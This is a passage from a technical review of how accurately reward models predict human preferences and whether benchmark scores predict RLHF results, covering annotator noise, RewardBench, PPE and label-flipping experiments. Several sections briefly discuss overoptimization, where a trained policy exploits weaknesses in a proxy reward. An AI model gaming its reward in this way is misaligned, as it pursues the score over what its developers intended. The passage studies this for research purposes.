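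The quality of the human checking also mattered. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Checks by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4, while checks by annotators with outside tools and detailed guidelines raised it to 74.2. The experimental version also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and it improved, which suggests that many of those labels had been wrong.

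The training pairs came from more than 40 public sources, so some arena votes could have appeared in both training and test. The model that scored 77.3 percent on that test scored only 68.7 percent on Jia and colleagues' everyday requests. Overlap could explain the drop, but so could the everyday set's lack of technical questions, where one response is often correct and the other wrong.

### When different people label the training and test data

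If training and test labelers have different preferences, a reward model should be more accurate on labels from the labelers it was trained on. OpenAI tested this for InstructGPT by dividing its labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 percent for labelers in the training groups and 69.6 percent for those left out. The gap of about 3 points is small, but OpenAI had hired and instructed all of these labelers for the same job.

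Differences between projects can be much larger. Meta tested SteamSHP, a reward model trained largely on Reddit votes, and found that it matched 75.7 percent of held-out Reddit votes but only 34.2 percent of Anthropic's harmlessness labels. Random noise in the labels could have pulled the score toward 50 percent but could not have pushed it below. The score was this low because SteamSHP had learned to reward helpful answers, while Anthropic's labelers were judging which response to a risky request did less harm.

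Li and colleagues compared two reward models on the same arena votes, excluding ties. One was the arena's own model, trained on more than five million human votes, and the other was a public Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

| Requests | Pairs | Arena's model (32B) | Public model (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
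| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

A higher score than the public model's 59.6 percent on general requests was clearly possible. With 376 pairs, sampling error is about 5 points either way, far less than the 15-point gap. For specialist knowledge, the gap could be chance. The models differ in both size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the annotators. But size alone probably explains little of the gap. In *WorldPM*'s fine-tuning tests, models with 72 billion parameters beat those with 7 billion by only 1.4 to 3.1 points on arena votes.

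The public model also scored 70.6 percent on the PPE votes and 66.9 percent on Jia and colleagues' everyday requests. Its accuracy therefore varied by 11 points across three samples of votes from the same website.

### Scaling without progress on subjective choices

WorldPM tested the effect of data on a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, treated the answer with more net votes as the better one, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They measured the models' loss on three kinds of test.

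On adversarial tests, which include well-written answers that contain errors or miss the question, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On objective tests, such as mathematics and coding, the smallest model did not improve on any test and the largest improved on all of them. On subjective tests, the loss soon leveled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the one with 7 billion. The labels for the subjective tests came from arena users, the trained annotators of HelpSteer2, and GPT-4.

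Wang and colleagues think the cause is a conflict over style. Early in training, the model relied heavily on length. It was right on 82 percent of validation pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57 percent of those where they preferred the shorter one. With more training, it relied less on length and improved on the second group. If arena users reward long answers and heavy formatting, a model that stops rewarding them will score lower on those users' preferences.

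To test this, the researchers combined each model's score with four style features (length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages) and fitted the weights to the test labels. The 72-billion-parameter model then beat the smaller one on arena votes, which fits their explanation. But more training data still didn't improve the results. Style also can't explain why performance on HelpSteer2 didn't improve with scale, because adding the style features hardly changed the scores there.

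Noisy labels could explain a loss that levels off, but they don't explain a rising loss alone. Overconfidence may contribute, since exaggerated score differences raise the loss even when the ranking is right. But Wang and colleagues' adjustment also rescaled the scores, which should correct general overconfidence, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

A mismatch between Stack Exchange voters and arena voters fits the evidence better. People on Stack Exchange mostly judge answers to technical questions, while arena users ask about anything. The source of the votes affects accuracy. When the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, accuracy on arena votes was 62.8 percent for the model trained on Stack Exchange, 60.2 percent for Quora and 55.1 percent for Reddit.

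A judge's instructions can also determine whether scale appears to help. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 responses, and AI judges rated the selections. One judge was told to value concise answers, and its ratings kept rising until the reward model had seen about 10 million pairs. Another was told only to choose the answer people would prefer, and it tended to favor longer responses. Its ratings of the largest model's selections peaked after 0.6 million pairs.

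Fine-tuning on ordinary preference data narrowed the gap only slightly. The fine-tuned models matched 63 to 69 percent of arena votes, depending on the size of the model and the dataset. Using a dataset of 800,000 pairs instead of one with 7,000 added 2 to 3 points, or less than half a point per doubling, though the datasets differ in more than size.

### Everyday choices

Jia and colleagues took 10,794 arena votes on creative and everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the response pairs and found both responses acceptable in more than 92 percent. The researchers also used the requests to build DailyBench, a set of 522 prompts for ranking language models. They then tested seven reward models on held-out votes and compared the results with RewardBench 2, a benchmark that concentrates on correctness.

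| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Everyday choices |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3B | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Llama 8B | 71.8% | 62.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B, revised | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, original | 59.0% | 62.3% |

Reward models' scores spanned 25 points on RewardBench 2 but only 9 points on everyday, subjective choices. Below the top three models, a higher benchmark score brought no advantage on these choices. The top three led the rest by about 5 points, however, so progress on subjective choices hadn't stopped.

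Jia and colleagues conclude that accuracy on subjective tasks has a ceiling of about 70 percent, noting that annotators agree only 70 to 80 percent of the time. They treat the agreement rate as the ceiling, but agreement in that range allows a ceiling anywhere from 70 to 89 percent. The arena's own model later matched 74 percent of votes on general requests, although those requests may have been easier.

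They also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on votes from the same collection. Accuracy rose from 59.5 to 64.6 percent on unfamiliar topics but fell from 65.1 to 62.3 percent on a second test. We would expect this mixed result if the votes were nearly unpredictable. But the whole collection had fewer than 11,000 votes, a fifth of them ties, and the arena's operator used hundreds of times as many.

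Accuracy rose to about 97 percent when the model also received a description of what the user valued, such as brevity or detail. GPT-4o had written these descriptions after reading both responses, producing one set of reasons to prefer each. The model only had to work out which response a description had been written to favor, so the result doesn't show that 97 percent of votes are predictable.

### Judging the quality of writing

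The widest gap between reward models on the same labels comes from WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 English, 600 Chinese). Ying, Li and colleagues designed it in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) to test taste in writing, with correctness removed as a factor. Its 51 categories run from poetry to résumés and cover letters.

Twenty language models each wrote five texts for every writing task. An automatic filter removed about 15 percent of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the task. Trained annotators, three per text, then rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of the three annotators favored the same text, the ratings differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length.

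Four scalar reward models, the usual kind that gives each response a single score, averaged 52.7 percent on these pairs, close to guessing. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reasoning reward model that writes out an assessment before it chooses, did best, with 81.8 percent in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese.

All the models were scored against the same labels, so they had the same ceiling. With 1,200 English pairs, sampling error is about 2 points, which puts that ceiling at roughly 80 percent or higher. The best scalar model in English scored 62.6 percent, at least 17 points below the ceiling, and label noise can't explain that gap. The ceiling is high partly because the selection removed many of the close pairs that an ordinary test would include.

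The result is weaker evidence that reasoning itself improves accuracy. The other two reasoning reward models scored between 50 and 63 percent, and the average for all three across both languages was 65 percent. General-purpose language models used as judges averaged 53.9 percent, and those that reasoned at length did no better than the others. So something specific to RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B or its training accounts for its higher score, but the paper doesn't identify it.

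Length may have affected the results despite the matching. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so an unusually long text was more likely to be a preferred one. The results also probably contain an error, because two scalar models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres. Leaving one of them out would raise the scalar average by less than a point.

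Ying and colleagues also emphasize how much accuracy varied by genre. On Chinese poetry, one scalar model scored 18 percent and another 82 percent. But nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests a sample of about 11 pairs. Random guessing on so few pairs would often give scores anywhere from 20 to 80 percent.

LitBench, an earlier test of creative writing, takes its labels from Reddit upvotes. Ying and colleagues object that upvotes also reflect popularity and timing. A reward model that reads only the stories can't know when someone posted them, so timing acts as noise and lowers the highest accuracy the model can reach. Popularity could raise measured accuracy, because if voters consistently favor certain themes, a model can learn to predict that without learning anything about good writing.

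## Benchmarks: what they score and whether the scores predict the trained policy

A benchmark can avoid most annotator disagreement by using pairs in which one response is better for a reason that anyone can check, such as a bug in the other. Reward models score far higher on such pairs than on raw human labels. The scores predict the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well, but they predict the results of reinforcement learning less well.

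### Pairs with a known better answer

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 such pairs in four sections. The Chat section usually pairs a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with Alpaca 7B's. Chat Hard includes fluent answers to a slightly different question from the one asked. In the Safety section, the correct choice is a refusal if the request is dangerous, and a helpful answer if the request is harmless but contains alarming words. The Reasoning section pairs correct code or mathematics with versions that contain an error, sometimes a change of only one or two tokens.

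The team also ran the models on four older collections of human judgments: OpenAI's summaries, Reddit votes and two sets from Anthropic.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 96.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 74.3% |
| FsfairX, 8B | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 74.9% |
| Starling, 34B | 96.9% | 57.2% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 71.4% |
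| Tulu 2 DPO, 70B | 97.5% | 60.5% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 52.8% |

Label noise could account for much of the gap between the Chat scores and the last column. A model that orders 97 percent of pairs correctly would match only 82 percent of labels if each label had a 16 percent chance of being reversed, the rate implied by 73 percent agreement. ArmoRM scored 74 percent. The rest of its gap is probably because two summaries of the same post are usually much closer in quality than GPT-4 Turbo's answer and Alpaca's.

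Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling for the older test sets at 60 to 70 percent because annotators disagree. That is too low for at least two of the sets, since Meta's reward model had already passed 70 percent on OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness labels.

Noise also doesn't explain every low score on the older labels. Tulu 2 DPO is a chatbot, and it rates a response by how much DPO training raised the probability of that response. It scored 52.8 percent on the same labels where FsfairX scored 74.9 percent, so most of its shortfall comes from the model itself rather than from label noise.

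Verified pairs also reveal persistent errors that noisy labels can hide. On 134 Chat Hard pairs in which the wrong response answered a similar but different question, Starling chose the right one only 31 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model must have been rewarding something that the wrong answers had more of.

### One right answer among four

Leading reward models soon passed 90 percent on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, and the highest in the paper was 84.1 percent, from the 8-billion-parameter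 Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

| Domain | Prompts | How the team identified right answers | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among AI answers, then a check by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rules, then a check by hand | 96.7% |
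| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers responded to an altered prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Written and checked by hand | 81.2% |

Models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original, but part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the correct answer above three wrong ones. A model with a 90 percent chance of scoring it above each wrong answer would score it above all three only 73 percent of the time if the comparisons were independent.

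The labels are also imperfect. In the Factuality domain, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the responses, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30 percent of cases on which the two models disagreed. A response with an error that both models missed would still count as correct. Scores in the small domains are also imprecise, because with 160 prompts the sampling error is about 7 points either way.

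The Ties domain covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets full credit only if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Suppose it scores red 2.0, green 1.4, and brown, a wrong answer, 1.2. The order is correct, but the gap between red and green is 0.6, while the gap between green and brown is only 0.2. A policy optimized against these scores would gain more reward by switching from green to red than by switching from brown to green. A reward model could learn this kind of arbitrary preference from labels that force a choice between equally good responses.

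### The current leaders

The same Skywork model was still among the strongest in mid-2026. In June, *Skill-RM* (2026) listed it at 84.1 percent, ahead of a 32-billion-parameter system that judges responses against written criteria (82.3 percent) and the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM (76.5 percent).

Some newer scores aren't comparable with these. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 prompts for developing its method. Dropping Ties would raise the Skywork model's score to 84.7 percent and lower the score of LMUnit, the runner-up in the original paper, from 82.1 to 80.5 percent.

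Progress has been faster on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can recognize a correct answer regardless of its style. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer is the more polished one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the Skywork team's comparison, in which six earlier reward models average 65 to 72 percent and the team's experimental model reaches 96 percent. On the hard pairs, one of the team's earlier models scored 42 percent and the experimental one scored 93.5 percent, but the experimental model matched only 79.8 percent of arena votes.

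### Votes with the noise left in

Those votes come from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark designed to reflect what real users choose (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*). Its human-preference part contains 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. The accuracy calculation leaves out ties and takes every other vote as cast, so careless votes count as much as careful ones.

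Frick and colleagues used a large set of votes partly to reduce the effect of noise in individual votes. The set's size makes the score precise, with a sampling error of about 1 point, but it can't raise the accuracy ceiling, because each vote is still one person's choice.

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* lists scores for the harder prompts, on which the best reward model matched 66.6 percent of votes. A baseline that ranks responses by length matched 59.8 percent, slightly more than a reward model with 340 billion parameters did.

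The other part of PPE uses automatic checks instead of votes. It has 2,555 prompts from five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, with 32 responses to each. The length baseline helps predict votes, but it did worse than guessing here, picking the correct response over an incorrect one 46 percent of the time on average and 31 percent of the time in coding.

Noise matters less for ranking chatbots than for ranking single responses, because averaging over many votes cancels errors that would mislead training on individual responses. One 27-billion-parameter reward model matched only 56.6 percent of the votes on hard prompts. But when it ranked the 20 chatbots in the dataset by their average results, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the users' ranking, where 1 means the two are identical.

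### Predicting best-of-n results

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is for best-of-n sampling. They drew 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet gone through preference training. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The prompts came from seven tests, most with checkable answers, such as math problems and programming tasks. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its selected responses was 0.87.

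This is strong evidence that the benchmark measures something useful, but the conditions were favorable. The team chose a weak generator because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. For 14 reward models that the team trained on ordinary labels and also used for reinforcement learning, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.65.

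### Reinforcement learning and the plateau

The benchmark was much less predictive of reinforcement learning results. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
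|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

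Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points but the trained policies differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score.

The three reward models from a different lineage than the policy had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they hardly improved the policy through PPO. They were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with the Tulu policy but was fine-tuned by a different organization.

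The best-of-16 responses came from the model that PPO started from, so these reward models could evidently judge that model's usual responses well. Their errors may have mattered only once PPO moved the policy toward responses it had rarely written before, though Malik and colleagues didn't test this. Alternatively, the reward models' scores may have had a wider range, so the same KL penalty restrained the policy less. Malik and colleagues found the same gap when they repeated the runs with a weaker penalty, but a stronger penalty would have tested this explanation better.

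The same problem affected RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE on these 17 runs. We also can't detect overoptimization from the plateau, because the team reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that peaked and then got worse would look as good as one that kept its gains.

### A test with real users

Frick and colleagues judged the trained policies by human votes. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the team took the highest-scoring response as chosen and another at random as rejected, and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these pairs with DPO. Over six days, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models and three unmodified ones.

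Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the outcome best, with a correlation of 0.77. Among these nine high-performing reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse outcomes. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots barely predicted the outcome. When Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, PPE's correlation rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.

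With only nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. On the hard prompts, the correlation between accuracy and outcome is about 0.71 with all nine models, but about 0.28 without the two named Athene, which Frick and several co-authors had also worked on. The nine policies differed little in quality, since users would prefer the best to the worst about 56 percent of the time.

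The test and the outcome also came from the same website, so they share its users' biases. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the outcome for style, accuracy on human votes predicted it slightly less well, while accuracy on the automatic checks predicted it as well as before. PPE and RewardBench 2 may each have looked good in its own team's experiments because each predicted outcomes that resembled what it measured.

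### Similar accuracy, different overoptimization

Wen and colleagues removed human noise from the test by using a gold reward. They trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the gain in gold reward from optimizing a policy against the proxy, divided by the gain from optimizing against the gold reward directly.

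The Spearman correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy was therefore informative, but policies trained against equally accurate reward models could still differ widely. The 90 combinations came from only ten models, so they provide less information than 90 independent tests would.

Overoptimization also depended on the gold reward. When the gold reward came from the model trained on unflipped labels, it hardly fell as best-of-n drew more responses. When it came from a model trained with 15 percent of labels flipped, it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. The Gaussian formula that links accuracy to gain can't produce such a decline. But a gold reward learned from flipped labels is distorted, so the experiment doesn't show how common these declines would be if people supplied the gold reward.

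The test pairs that gave the best predictions for PPO compared one of the best responses with a middling one, while those for best-of-n compared a middling response with a poor one. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO moves the policy further, into a region where most responses are good and the reward model has to distinguish between them.

In best-of-n sampling, accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on math, while accuracy on other types of prompts had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and to 0.67 for PPO. The calibration of a reward model's probabilities was almost no help in predicting the trained policy's performance.

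### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Accuracy measures only whether the scores are in the right order, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy writes the short and the long edit of the job application equally often, and a reward model ranks them correctly with scores of 5.01 and 5.00. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens a response according to how far its score is from the policy's average, and here that distance is only 0.005. With scores of 5 and 4, the distance would be 0.5, and each update would be 100 times as large.

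Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance. It is the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's responses to a prompt and their mean. They proved that the time needed to raise the gold reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The limit applies no matter how accurate the reward model is.

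Multiplying every score by 100 would fix the problem in the example of the two edits, and developers often normalize scores for this reason. Normalization can also undo much of the shrinkage that random label flips cause. It helps less if a reward model uses most of its range to separate good responses from gibberish that the policy never writes, and gives the policy's actual responses similar scores.

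Razin and colleagues also proved that a reward model that ranks almost every pair of responses in the wrong order can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate reward model can. This happens when the inaccurate model scores one good response much higher than all the others, because the policy soon learns to write that response and the order of the rest hardly matters. This is an extreme case, constructed for a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for each response.

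To test whether the effect occurs in practice, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They varied how many of the reward model's training pairs came from the policy itself. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
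|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one learned reward worked better than the gold reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

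Across six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward after one pass. Accuracy, averaged over both kinds of pairs, had a correlation of −0.40. The negative correlation is due in large part to the squeezed reward, which the team designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These results also suggest another reason a reward model might suit one policy and not another. The variance of the scores depends on which responses the policy writes, so a reward model can give one policy's responses clearly different scores and another's nearly equal ones. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies.

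### The Accuracy Paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied the accuracy of these reward models by stopping their training at different points. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

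The main weakness is that three other reward models judged the policies, and no people rated the answers. The judges were 69.6 percent accurate on relevance, 77.8 percent on factuality and 70.9 percent on completeness, while the most accurate reward models under test reached about 69, 77 and 70 percent. A judge that is only about as accurate as the best reward model can't reliably show that training against that model gave a worse policy.

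Besides changing accuracy, stopping reward model training early may leave the scores less widely spread, which would push the policy less at the same settings. Chance is also a problem when a team tries many reward models and picks the best result. If ten models were equally useful, the most accurate would give the best result only one time in ten.

Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give more suitable rewards. In the relevance task, the reward model that trained the best policy gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one, which fits the theory of reward variance. In the factuality task, its rewards varied less than those of the most accurate model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge using only one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. Their results are a reason to doubt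 that the most accurate reward model always trains the best policy, but they don't establish that moderate accuracy is better.

### What accuracy does predict

Accuracy is still useful, even though a reward model that ranks responses perfectly can train a policy slowly and better scores often bring no improvement. Malik and colleagues showed this with three reward models trained on flipped labels. One scored 41.4 percent on RewardBench 2 and raised the policy's average from 54.1 to 56.4, less than half the gain from the nine good ones. Another scored 22.1 percent, close to guessing, and did not improve the policy. The worst scored 6.1 percent, which means it had largely learned the reverse of the intended preference, and it lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

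Agreement with human votes did not reveal part of this damage. The reward model that scored 41.4 percent on RewardBench 2 matched 62.2 percent of PPE's human votes, which is within the range of 59.5 to 63.5 percent for the nine good reward models.

Accuracy also determines how much of the optimization goes toward the intended goal. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4 percent, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but not in gold reward. More accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

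A developer can therefore use a benchmark to rule out bad reward models and to choose one for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend applying the highest-scoring model's training recipe to a model from the same lineage as the policy, rather than simply using the highest-scoring model itself.

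## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

The flip rate of a real preference dataset is unknown, so researchers study noise by reversing a chosen share of the training labels. They then compare a model trained on the altered labels with the same model trained on the originals. Reward models usually keep most of their accuracy in these tests. Moderate noise also does little harm to policies, but they get worse quickly once about 40 percent of the labels are wrong.

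### Added flips and existing noise

The share that researchers flip is not the total share of wrong labels, because the original labels contain errors too. Suppose 16 percent of the labels are wrong and a researcher flips 25 percent of all labels at random. A quarter of the wrong labels become right, which leaves 12 percent wrong. A quarter of the right ones become wrong, which adds 21 percent. The total is 33 percent, not 41. For an existing rate e and an added rate p,

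combined rate = e + p − 2ep

The existing errors leave 68 percent of the margin of the vote, and flipping 25 percent of the labels halves that to 34 percent. The flips halve the margin however noisy the labels already were, so making up for them always takes about four times as many labels.

### Reward models keep most of their accuracy

Shen and colleagues flipped labels in the four datasets they had used to study scaling, including UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge. They trained reward models from four base models and measured how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept when they flipped 30 percent of the labels.

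| Dataset | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 Chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| Arena votes | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

On RewardBench, the Chat and Safety scores hardly changed until 40 percent of the labels were flipped. Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are extremely robust to noise.

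Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes the losses look small, because guessing already scores 50 percent. A reward model that falls from 70 to 55 percent keeps 79 percent of its peak accuracy but only a quarter of its advantage over guessing. If Llama 2 7B started near 70 percent on HH-RLHF, as reward models often do, it lost most of that advantage.

Most of the other losses are about as large as theory predicts. Random flips shrink the margins without reversing them, so accuracy would not fall with unlimited data. With limited data, flipping 30 percent of the labels multiplies the amount needed by 1/(1 − 0.6)², or 6.25, so it should hurt accuracy about as much as discarding 84 percent of the labels. That is equivalent to losing 2.6 doublings of the data. At 1.1 points per doubling, the rate OpenAI estimated for its summaries, accuracy would fall by about 3 points, and a model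 that started at 70 percent would keep 96 percent of its peak accuracy. Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF depended more on the amount of data, so larger losses there make sense.

The 78.9 percent for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF is too low for this explanation. The model may have memorized some of the flipped labels. The Chat version did much better on the same data, perhaps because Meta had already used part of HH-RLHF to train it.

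### Why accuracy can hide the damage

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, while flipping labels mainly changes the size of the score difference. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities moved toward one half as they flipped more labels, and that this happened faster on HH-RLHF and the arena votes than on the other datasets. They suggest that HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with. But they also found that its paired responses are unusually similar, which would produce small score differences even with perfect labels.

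Flipping labels even seemed to improve one measure, expected calibration error. This measure groups a model's predictions by probability and averages the gap between the predicted probability and how often the predictions came true. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench pairs, it fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30 percent of the labels were flipped.

The likely reason is that the original model was overconfident. Suppose a model is 95 percent confident on pairs where it is right 75 percent of the time, a gap of 20 percentage points. If flips lower its confidence to 80 percent and its accuracy to 72 percent, the gap shrinks to 8 points even though the model is less accurate.

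Errors in the test labels also make differences in accuracy look smaller, which hides some of the damage. Reward models with similar accuracy can still produce different policies, as Wen and colleagues found with their ten models trained on flipped labels.

### Policies get worse faster as noise rises

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label noise affects the policy itself. (This is a different Gao from the one who studied overoptimization with Schulman and Hilton.) The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogues. For each task, a reward model with 11 billion parameters served as the gold reward. A policy with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt. The researchers grouped these at random into four pairs, labeled the pairs with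 the gold reward, corrupted a set share of the labels, and trained the policy with DPO.

The gold reward defined the correct labels, so the share of labels flipped on purpose was the total noise rate. The outcome measure was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold reward scored the trained policy's response higher than the starting policy's.

Below a noise rate of 30 percent, 10 more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45 percent noise, but with completely random labels the policy ended up worse than it started.

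The curve may steepen because each further increase in noise removes a larger share of the remaining margin. Going from 20 to 30 percent noise reduces the margin from 60 to 40 percent of its original size, which leaves plenty to learn from, while going from 40 to 50 percent removes everything that was left. The number of labels needed, relative to noiseless data, rises from 2.8 to 6.25 times as many in the first case, and from 25 times to infinity in the second.

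Gao and colleagues cite noise rates of roughly 20 to 40 percent in real datasets, which would put some of them close to the steep part of this curve. However, several of these figures are rates at which reward models or AI judges disagreed with individual human labels. If 16 percent of the human labels are wrong, a judge that disagrees with 30 percent of them is wrong on only about 21 percent of pairs.

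Weaker optimization may also have contributed to the lower win rates. With noisy labels and a fixed KL penalty, DPO keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Gao and colleagues tried stronger penalties as a remedy, but these didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, as we would expect if the policy was already moving too little. Final win rates can't show whether the policy peaked and then declined, so they are weak evidence about overoptimization.

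### Corrupting graded labels

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on graded labels instead of binary choices. Their method learns the boundaries between grades, such as the score difference that separates "slightly better" from "better". They corrupted the labels of HelpSteer2, which run from −3 to +3, and trained a Llama 3.1 8B reward model on the corrupted labels.

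One experiment replaced some labels with a grade drawn at random from all seven. A random grade often points in the right direction, and only three of the seven reverse a given preference, so replacing 25 percent of the labels reverses about 11 percent of the full set.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Preferences turned into ties | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
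| 25% | 11% | 4% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
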